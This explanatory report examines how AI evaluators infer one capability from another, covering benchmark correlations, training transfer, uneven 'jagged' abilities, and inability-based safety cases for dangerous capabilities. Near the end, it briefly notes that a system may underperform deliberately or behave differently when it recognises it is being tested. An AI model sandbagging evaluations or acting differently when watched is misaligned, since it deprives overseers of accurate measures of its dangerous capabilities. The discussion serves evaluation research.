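Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions in training, can create a correlation between test scores or weaken one. Suppose skill at A and skill at B are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. If half of the models gained 20 points on both tests from leaked answers, the scores would correlate at 0.50. If instead the skills correlated at 0.73 and the same leak affected only the test of A, the correlation between the scores would fall to 0.52.

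Rewording benchmark questions is one way to check whether a correlation is misleading. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on paraphrased questions and found that their accuracy usually fell but their ranking stayed largely the same. If other benchmarks behave the same way, rank correlations are safer than claims about a model's absolute level of capability. But a stable ranking doesn't rule out contamination that affects the same models on every benchmark, so an evaluator who suspects this needs new questions rather than reworded ones.

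A shared format can also produce a correlation. If one language model grades both tests, a system whose style earns higher grades from that model will do well on both. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* examines whether pairs of benchmarks correlate because they test similar concepts or because they have similar formats. A simple check is to correlate A with a third test that has B's format but a quite different subject. If that correlation is as high as the one between A and B, the format may explain both.

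When differences in setup affect test scores in unrelated ways, they add noise, which weakens correlations. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. The date changed nine models' scores on three sets of questions, but no date was consistently better. Across pairs of models or tests, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

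The way a test is run can greatly change a model's score. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 10.7% for Qwen3-14B-Base on ACPBench, a test of planning, while *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. A table that mixed scores from the two papers could show correlations, or gaps, that come entirely from how each team ran the test. Before combining sources, an evaluator can look for a model that appears in both and compare its scores.

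### Training on A and measuring B

All of these checks use models as developers built them. Researchers can go further by training one model on A alone and measuring B before and after. The model's age, its size and the developer's other choices stay the same, so they can't explain a change in B.

Huan and colleagues ran this experiment with mathematics, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempted the problems itself, and training rewarded correct answers. The table gives average scores in per cent.

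| | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths** | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| **Other reasoning** (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| **Other tasks** (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The table has 51.0 where the paper prints 60.0, because the four scores behind it average 51.0.) Huan and colleagues conclude that gains from reinforcement learning on maths carry over to other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning often worsens performance on them. They saw the same contrast in more than 20 publicly available models.

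The low starting score on ACPBench makes the transfer to other reasoning look larger than it was. Without that test, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 37.5. Huan and colleagues also calculate a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain on maths. The index for other reasoning after reinforcement learning is about 80%, but replacing the starting score of 10.7 with Cheng and colleagues' 54.3 would reduce it to about 14%.

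Later experiments weaken the contrast between the two methods. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same weak transfer after fine-tuning the model for one pass through their maths examples. When they continued for eight passes, scores on several other subjects dipped, recovered and ended above where they started, with programming rising from 37.5% to 55.1% and science from 44.1% to 63.3%. A short experiment that finds no transfer is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

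The result depended on the training material and the model. Training on poor-quality solutions lowered the programming score to 20.4%, and a smaller model gained only two points in programming from the good ones. Training on long worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised programming to 43.8% and science to 53.0%, which suggests that part of what carried over was a habit of checking and backtracking rather than knowledge of maths. The models also became more willing to answer harmful requests. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a similar account of the debate, in which fine-tuning can generalise under suitable conditions.

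Reinforcement learning doesn't transfer reliably either. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the maths problems from Huan and colleagues' project. The Qwen model improved in science and planning and got worse at using tools. The Gemma model did the reverse. But Gemma hardly improved at maths itself, rising from 80.9% to 82.9% on one test and falling slightly on another, so its results are weak evidence of how getting better at maths affects other capabilities.

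Cheng and colleagues also found that a gain can depend on how many attempts the model gets. Maths training raised the share of a set of programming problems that the Qwen model solved at the first attempt from 20% to 26%. The share it solved within 1,024 attempts hardly changed, going from 63% to about 64%. Training had made the model more likely to use methods that worked, but had not extended the range of problems it could eventually solve. Whether this counts as transfer depends on whether the capability claim is about one attempt or a thousand.

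#### Comparing with other training

If a model gets better at B after training on A, the improvement may not come from A's subject matter. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate version of a small Qwen model on each of four subjects, using 5,000 problems per subject, and tested every version on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
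|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths** | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| **Science** | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| **Logic** | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| **Puzzles** | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on maths improved the science score, but training on puzzles improved it twice as much, and logic also did better than maths. The first row alone could therefore suggest a special link between maths and science. Logic problems raised the maths score almost as much as maths problems did, so most of the gain from maths problems can't have come from learning maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training had already included a lot of maths, and that training on any of the four subjects was enough to activate what it had learned. Logic and puzzle scores improved much less when the model wasn't trained on those subjects directly.

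Part of the gain in science may come from learning the answer format. The model started at about 10% on a four-option test, where guessing would give 25%, so it was probably failing to give answers in the required form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how to separate gains in formatting from gains in reasoning. After a model was trained to produce mathematical counterexamples, its score on one maths benchmark rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, where it already gave answers in the right form, its score rose from 83% to 88%. The smaller gain is the better guide to how much reasoning improved, although a starting score of 83% also leaves less room for improvement.

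Learning from a teacher model can also improve a model in subjects it wasn't taught. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model learned from a stronger teacher's feedback on its answers to programming and science questions and generally got better at maths. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts improved maths and programming nearly as much as training on maths did. A convincing experiment therefore needs a comparison model that gets the same amount of training, by the same method, on a subject unrelated to B.

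Some transfer between capabilities is broad. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer's command line would respond to an agent's actions. Over 100 training steps, the model's score on that task rose by 14 points. Its scores also rose by almost 12 points each for predicting the results of software work and web searches, and by 5 for tool calls. All of these tasks involve predicting how an environment reacts, so it makes sense that they share a skill. However, the starting model had no earlier training of this kind, and without a comparison model it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the command-line data.

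The effect of training in one subject on performance in another can also depend on the direction of transfer and the order of training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on maths after science lowered the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, while training on maths before science raised it to 40.8%. An evaluator applying such a result to her own system should look for an experiment with a similar model, training method and order of training.

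### What to do with the link

Each check supports a different decision about the correlation.

| What the evaluator finds | What she should do |
|---|---|
| **The correlation disappears among models of the same generation or size** | Discard it if she knows the new system's generation or size |
| **It reverses within the group to which the system belongs** | Discard the pooled figure and use the one for the group, if the group is large enough |
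| **It falls but stays positive** | Shrink it to the lower figure |
| **It is lower among recent models, but there are few of them** | Shrink it part of the way |
| **The developer concentrated on A and neglected B** | Shrink it, and more so if training on A has done little for B in similar models |
| **It depends on leaked questions, a shared grader or mixed setups** | Discard it and calculate a new one from clean scores |
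| **It survives the other checks, but training on A does not improve B** | Keep it for prediction only |

It is better to correct for date and size together, in one calculation. Newer models are often larger, so the two effects overlap, and subtracting each in full would count the overlap twice.

Using a correlation only for prediction means applying it to systems trained in the usual way, not using it to judge how changing one capability would affect the other. For example, if broad training makes models good at both programming and security, a high programming score is evidence of security skill in a broadly trained model. But a developer shouldn't expect to create security skill by drilling a model on programming puzzles, or to remove it by making the model worse at programming.

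Even when an experiment shows that training on A improves B, a pass on A may be weak evidence of B. The improvement may be only two points, which is too little to help with a prediction, or B may already be so common among models that a pass on A adds no information. An evaluator can use the experiment to judge whether the link is likely to hold when a developer tries to improve A, but she still needs the scores of comparable models to know how strong the link is.

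Performance in one domain may also predict performance in another better than the reverse. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a language model to compare records of different systems at work, and predicted the systems' capabilities from those comparisons. Records of coding and cybersecurity tasks predicted capability in maths and science about as well as records from those subjects did. But maths records predicted coding capability with 18 times the error of coding records, and science records did so with 11 times the error. An evaluator choosing a proxy test would do better to watch a system carry out long practical tasks than to rely on its answers to exam questions.

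## Why links between human abilities may fail in AI systems

A student who answers a few hundred medical questions correctly can usually handle many cases that the exam left out, because in people one medical skill is a good sign of another. Most people who judge an AI system have never seen a table of model scores, so they assume its skills are linked in the ways they have seen in humans. That assumption may be badly wrong, because it is based on a population the system does not belong to.

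Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a short exam is enough for people. Someone could misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but only a few misunderstandings are common. A person who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly, and every haiku she writes will be wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a few questions, called a keystone, that nobody with a human misunderstanding would answer correctly. Let F be the set of interpretations of a concept that people actually hold, each of which labels every example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in F,

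f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies that f = f*

The guarantee covers only interpretations in F. An AI system's answers may follow a pattern that no person's answers would follow, in which case the system can answer every keystone question correctly and still make mistakes on other questions.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) made an early measurement of how people apply these links between human abilities to language models. In an online survey, respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

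For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate for the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, didn't affect estimates for arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to pick pairs that were more likely to change estimates, and used mostly those in later rounds. BERT also learned to predict which new pairs would do so, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. So people generalise in fairly regular ways. They also react more to failure than to success, as BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

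A stronger model can do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people choose to give it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user gives the weaker model only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. She concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, and it gets a third of them wrong. It also answers the multivariable questions correctly, so it is worse for her only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps.

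Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by scoring eight of them on how well their answers matched people's expectations, which they predicted with BERT. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally. It scored lowest, at 0.379, when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, to represent a user who relies on a model only if she is 99% sure of it. The highest score under that weighting was 0.392, from Alpaca, a much weaker model.

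That difference is too small to establish a reversal, especially since it comes from 500 random pairs, most of which would not change anyone's mind. Because the weights are so heavy, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. It implies that people, on average, put the probability of a correct answer to those questions at a little over 0.6 for both models. The evidence better supports the conclusion that people would have been no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's.

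Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found one reason for such errors. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of their 414 school maths problems, compared with 67% for people. Its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got that problem wrong. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, although the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's success. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

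In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. People did better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI did far better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. But 34% of participants ended up giving the AI both sets when it had a name and a typing animation, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a black box. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the result suggests that a human-like presentation encourages people to assume that abilities linked in humans are also linked in AI.

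Later experiments have had mixed results. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices, though it studied preferences, not skills. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (2025), Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström showed 900 people identical records of predictions, attributed to a human forecaster, an AI model or a random device. Past success raised expectations most when people thought the forecaster was human. People may therefore infer less from an AI system's record than from a person's, at least when the task stays the same.

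### Defining a concept and using it

A person who can define a concept can normally use it. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models by asking seven, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts by judging whether an example was valid, writing an example, or editing one so that it did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote text that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme. The researchers call such failures potemkins, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

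When the models gave a correct definition, their failure rate was 40% both for producing examples and for editing them. They misjudged about 28% of examples, which is reported as 0.55 because the scale sets guessing at 1.

In this sample, a correct definition was almost no evidence that a model could use the concept, because the models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even if they never produced a valid example of a concept they had defined wrongly, their overall success rate at producing examples would be 0.942 × 0.60 = 0.57, and knowing that the definition was correct would raise the expected rate only to 0.60.

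One objection is that giving a single definition is too easy a test of understanding, since a teacher would also want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this stricter test by also requiring correct answers to several questions about examples, and found only modest improvement on further questions. Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. Their reply to this is weaker, because they give examples of mistakes they think a person would not make but report no scores from people who took the same test. Without those scores, it is unclear how much weaker the link between defining a concept and using it is in models than in humans.

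The definition of a potemkin is also very strict, since one wrong answer after a correct keystone is enough. People who know what a sonnet is sometimes miscount syllables, but the framework treats human understanding as free of such slips. Some of the measured failures may therefore be slips that people also make.

Two automated checks in the paper rank the models differently. In one, a model produced an example and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it was valid. In the other, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the two least consistent of nine models on the first check and among the three best on the second. If both checks measured how coherently a model handles concepts, their rankings should have been more alike. The finding that models can explain concepts they can't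 apply is convincing, but the measured rates depend heavily on the method and come from models that developers have since replaced.

### Medical knowledge and medical help

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Participants received scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search.

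| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| **Models alone, given the full scenario** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **Models in conversation with participants** | 66–73% | not measured |
| **Participants with a model, final answer** | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming conditions.

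Help was lost both in what participants told the models and in what they took from the replies. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Participants had to choose among them, and 39% of the conditions in their final answers were right, so they were hardly better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad.

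Some of these errors were due to the models rather than the users. Doctors question patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, so a model that fails to ask lacks a capability that the job requires. Two participants who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words received opposite advice, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The second column shows a clearer deficiency, since the models chose the wrong action in 44% of cases without users involved.

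An evaluator can separate these causes by testing in stages. If the system fails when it has all the facts, it lacks the knowledge or the judgement. If it succeeds with all the facts but fails with users' messages, she can show the same messages to a doctor who can ask questions. If the doctor reaches the right answer, the system lacks the ability to draw out information. If the system gives good advice that users don't follow, the problem is how it explains the advice or how people respond, and more medical knowledge won't fix it.

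Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the results with real people. In some scenarios, models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly in different scenarios than people did.

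The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. But a gap between tests and practice persists in other work. Epoch AI recently tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

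### ARC-AGI-3 and how long a gap lasts

Some gaps between human and AI abilities close quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small turn-based games on a coloured grid, in which the player must work out the controls, rules and goal without instructions. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, humans could solve every game, while the four frontier models tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Some of those models were already widely used for programming. A person who can write complex software can almost certainly learn a simple game, but this link between abilities failed badly in those models.

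The two headline figures measure different things. "Humans can solve every game" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so a typical person might fail some of them. The models' score measures efficiency. If a person finished a level in 10 moves and a model needed 100, the model would get (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. But the testers stopped a model once it had used about five times as many moves as a person, so any level it completed would earn at least roughly 4%. A total below 1% therefore means that the models completed very few levels, not just that they were slow.

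| | System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2026** | Claude Opus 4.6 | No scaffold | 0.5% |
| **September 2026** | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard scaffold | 62.7% |
| **September 2026** | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's scaffold | 99.9% |
| **November 2026** | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard setup | 79% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

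Part of the rise may come from the change in setup, because the standard scaffold lets a model keep notes from one move to the next. Even in March, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers gave it a scaffold built with knowledge of similar games. So a near-zero score did not always mean that the model lacked the ability. But the same scaffold did not help on another game, where Opus 4.6 still scored 0%.

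Developers may also have trained for this kind of test. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models reason well mainly in areas where they have enough knowledge and developers can check answers automatically. It suggests that training on large numbers of similar puzzles explains some of the progress on the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them. If a model scores high on ARC-AGI-3 because it trained on similar games, its score is weaker evidence that it can handle other unfamiliar tasks. The score is still evidence of a real gain, because the official games are ones that developers have not seen and are deliberately different from the public ones.

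Gaps of this kind have been closing faster. The first ARC benchmark, released in 2019, remained hard for AI until 2024. The second was released in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%, and the 2026 winner scored 91%. On the third benchmark, the best score on a standard setup passed 60% within six months. Three benchmarks from one organisation can't establish a general rate, but an evaluator should date any claim that a system can't do what its other abilities would imply in a person.

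Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index to track this unevenness, often called jaggedness. They calculate how many standard deviations each of a model's scores is from the human average, cap that distance at 3 in either direction, and take the standard deviation of the results across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on competition maths and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and its index was lower, at 0.91.

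Morris and colleagues offer these two tasks only as an illustration, and the human baselines come from different groups, since people who enter maths competitions are not typical adults. The cap will also hide differences between tasks as models improve. A system 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 12 above on another would score 3 on both, so it would count as perfectly even on the index.

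### Where AI links may be stronger than human ones

Human experience can also lead people to underestimate how closely abilities are linked in AI systems. A good lawyer usually knows little medicine, because each profession takes years to learn. But a developer can train one model on both legal and medical texts, and larger or better-trained models tend to be better at both subjects. The general factor accounts for more of the variation in AI benchmark scores than in human test scores, though this is partly because the benchmark studies mix very weak models with strong ones.

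Ordinary people seem to expect an AI system's abilities to be uniform across topics. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and estimate how another person or an AI system had done on the same questions. Participants thought that an AI system's scores on the four topics would rise and fall together much more than a person's would. They still thought so after repeated feedback, although the true correlations were similar for AI systems and people.

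Kelly and colleagues call this a bias, but their experimental design removed the difference that participants expected. The researchers chose language models separately for each topic to match the human players' scores, so the "AI system" that participants judged could be a mixture of several models with a human pattern of strengths. Participants' expectations may have been right for ordinary models, even though they were wrong for that mixture.

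The evidence for strong and weak links mostly concerns different comparisons. Links between subjects, such as law and medicine, may well be stronger in AI systems than in people. Links that depend on what people find easy, such as those from solving hard problems to solving easy ones or from explaining a concept to using it, seem to be weaker. So if a system passes a law exam, an evaluator has more reason to expect it to pass a medical exam than she would with a human lawyer, but less reason to expect it to do a legal clerk's simplest tasks without mistakes.

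### What unevenness does to a benchmark score

When ability is uneven, an average score may describe nobody's experience of a system. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates this with a bridge. The pylons are tasks that the system can do correctly, and the planks between them are tasks for which it has to fill in an answer from its nearest knowledge. Long planks sag more. If the bridge alternates between planks of 2 metres and 8 metres, the average plank is 5 metres long. But someone who walks across spends 80% of the journey on the long planks, so the average length underfoot is

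0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the system has the correct answers at randomly scattered points. For a task at distance s from the nearest such point on one side and t from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is s × t / (s + t). The error is zero at these points and, within each gap between them, largest in the middle. Longer gaps have larger errors and contain more tasks. Because the points are random, the gap in which a user's task falls is, on average, twice as long as the average gap on the line.

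Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the planks to 1 and 4 metres. The average plank underfoot would fall to 3.4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer planks. In this model, a larger system makes smaller errors, but its performance is just as uneven. A user who can see the pylons can use the system on the short planks and do the other tasks herself. Gans shows that this selective use can be worthwhile even when relying on the system blindly is not, but that users may take a long time to learn where it is reliable.

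The bridge example overstates the problem for a well-designed benchmark. The misleading figure of 5 metres comes from counting each plank once, and a benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users meet them would give 6.8 metres. Gans's *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) states more generally that an organisation will do worse than the benchmark suggests when the system is worst at the tasks the organisation uses it for most. The table uses invented figures to show how far two firms' results could differ with the same system.

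| | System's score | Share of benchmark | Share of firm 1's work | Share of firm 2's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafting letters** | 95% | 1/3 | 70% | 10% |
| **Summarising** | 90% | 1/3 | 20% | 20% |
| **Checking figures** | 40% | 1/3 | 10% | 70% |
| **Overall success** | | 75% | 88.5% | 55.5% |

Gans recommends that providers publish scores by category so each buyer can weight them by its own mix of work. This helps only if performance within a category is reasonably even. Vafa and colleagues found that Llama-2 70B correctly tracked football players swapping positions in one question but failed on another with nearly the same wording. Buyers could not detect that inconsistency by reweighting category scores.

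### Replacing a human-based link with a measured one

An evaluator can start by writing down the link she is assuming, for example "95% of people who can do A can also do B". She can then look for earlier AI systems that have A and count how many of them have B. Until she has many such systems, she can combine the count with the human figure:

estimated share with B = (w × h + k) / (w + n)

Here h is the human share, n is the number of AI systems with A that she has checked, k is the number of those that have B, and w is the weight of the human share as evidence, measured in number of AI systems.

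The weight w should depend on how well links between human abilities have predicted AI abilities before. If these predictions are typically off by e, a standard result for estimating proportions gives w = h × (1 − h) / e² − 1. Suppose that 12 of 20 systems with A also have B.

| Typical error of human-based predictions | Weight of the human figure | Estimated share with B |
|---|---|---|
| **5 percentage points** | 18 systems | 0.77 |
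| **10 percentage points** | 3.75 systems | 0.66 |
| **20 percentage points** | 0.19 systems | 0.60 |

If links between human abilities have often been wrong by 20 percentage points when applied to AI systems, the human figure carries less weight than a single observation, and an evaluator can use the measured share of AI systems with ability A that also have ability B. She also needs the share of systems without A that have B, since the strength of the link is the difference between the two shares. Twenty versions of one developer's model provide much less evidence than twenty independent systems.

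Her tests of B should include tasks that people find trivial. Tests for humans omit these to save time, but failures on them are the ones she is most likely to miss if she relies on links between human abilities. She can also plot the system's success against the share of people who fail each task, as Dreyfuss and Raux did. If the line is flat, success on hard tasks gives her no reason to assume success on easy ones.

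The measurements have to match the claim. If B is something the public will do with the system's help, she needs results from members of the public, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients could replace them in the medical trial. If B depends on a scaffold, every system in the count should have one of similar quality. She should also date the estimate and repeat it for each new generation of models, because a link measured on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 would have been badly out of date by September.

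## Drawing conclusions about dangerous capabilities from related tests

Evaluators use tests of one capability, A, as a proxy for another, B, that could cause serious harm. If a system passes, they worry that it may also have B, and if it fails, they take this as a sign that it probably lacks B. These inferences depend on different facts, so the same test can be useful for one and nearly useless for the other. A pass is alarming if most systems with A also have B and few systems pass without A. A failure is reassuring if few systems have B without A and few systems with A fail.

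### Why a failure may reassure so little

In the running example, if the programming test is evidence about skill at finding flaws (B) only because it measures skill at programming (A), a failure lowers the credence in B only from 0.40 to 0.32. Out of every 100 systems, 45 fail. Of those, 40 lack A, and 30% of those 40 still have B. Failing even a perfect programming test couldn't lower the credence in B below 0.30.

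A stronger correlation helps only somewhat. At a correlation of 0.73, the median for Epoch AI's pairs of benchmarks, 15% of the systems without A have B. Failing the test for A then lowers the credence in B from 0.40 to 0.21, which is still a large chance of a dangerous capability.

Now suppose that A is strictly necessary for B, so no system has B without A. The credence in B then starts at 0.25. Only five of the 45 systems that fail the test have A, and half of those have B, so a failure lowers the credence in B to 0.06. All the remaining risk comes from systems that have A but fail the test. If only 2% of the systems with A failed instead of 10%, the credence would fall to 0.01.

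| | Credence in B before the test | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **30% of systems without A have B** | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| **5% of systems without A have B** | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| **No system without A has B** | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| **No system without A has B, but 40% of systems with A fail** | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The remaining risk nearly doubles if a few systems have B without A, and triples if the test misses 40% of capable systems.

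These figures assume that, among systems with A, those with B fail as often as those without it. Failing an easy test can be stronger evidence against B, because systems with B will almost never fail a test that takes far less skill than B does. Suppose that A is necessary for B, and that 10% of systems with A still fail the test, but only 1% of those that also have B do. A failure then brings the credence in B below 0.01. So a test well below the level of B is often better for ruling B out than one close to it. But systems soon pass easy tests as they improve.

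### When systems start to pass

If A is necessary for B, passing a test for A raises the credence that the system has B from 0.25 to 0.41. The system still probably lacks B, but the evaluator can no longer cite a lack of A as her best reason for thinking so.

Anthropic used a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests for earlier models, because failing them showed that a model lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI research dramatically. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it did so well on these tasks that they no longer provide evidence that it lacks that ability.

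Anthropic still concluded that the model could not dramatically speed up AI research, mainly because staff had used it every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It was right to be less confident, because staff impressions are harder to check than a failed test.

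In biology, Mythos Preview passed proxy tests that made it look more helpful to people than it was. It scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic also ran a trial closer to the capability of concern, in which biologists with PhDs used the model to write a complete laboratory protocol. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, down from 6.6 with the earlier model Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's threshold for concern was an average below 1.8. Even someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the difficult laboratory work.

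### What an argument from inability must establish

Engineers in safety-critical industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, the simplest version is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

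Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. It has three steps.

1. The developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise who uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a system that can't help with those can't help with harder ones.
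2. The developer chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The developer also estimates how well people at different levels of skill would do.
3. The developer runs the tests and argues that the system does not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

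A developer may conclude that a system lacks a dangerous capability, B, because it failed a test for a related capability, A. For this conclusion to follow, the developer must show that B requires A, that the test detects A when it is present, and that testers got the system's best performance.

The template accepts a proxy task if it resembles a necessary step in the attack or if it strongly predicts success for some other reason. Necessary steps are a much better basis for an inability argument, because a system that fails a task that is only a good predictor can still have a one-in-five chance of having B, as in the case of the 0.73 correlation. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the system does badly on, and that testing skills separately may miss what a system can do by combining them.

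To show that a test is sensitive, a developer needs to know how people with the relevant skills score on it. Experiments can establish this, but the participants may be less motivated than real attackers. If the pass mark is too high, a system that would be useful to a novice may fail.

How well a test draws out a model's ability can matter as much as the choice of task. On one of Anthropic's rule-out tasks, models had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic treated a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, just below the eight-hour threshold, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, well above the 40-hour threshold.

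Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. They add that a government could still have better training data than the evaluators. A system may also underperform deliberately, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

The template treats each claim as simply true or false, and its authors suggest attaching probabilities instead. The calculation is easy for a single doubtful claim. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure that B requires A, and thinks that otherwise the rates in the running example apply. A failure is equally likely in both cases, so her credence in B afterwards is

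0.80 × 0.06 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.11

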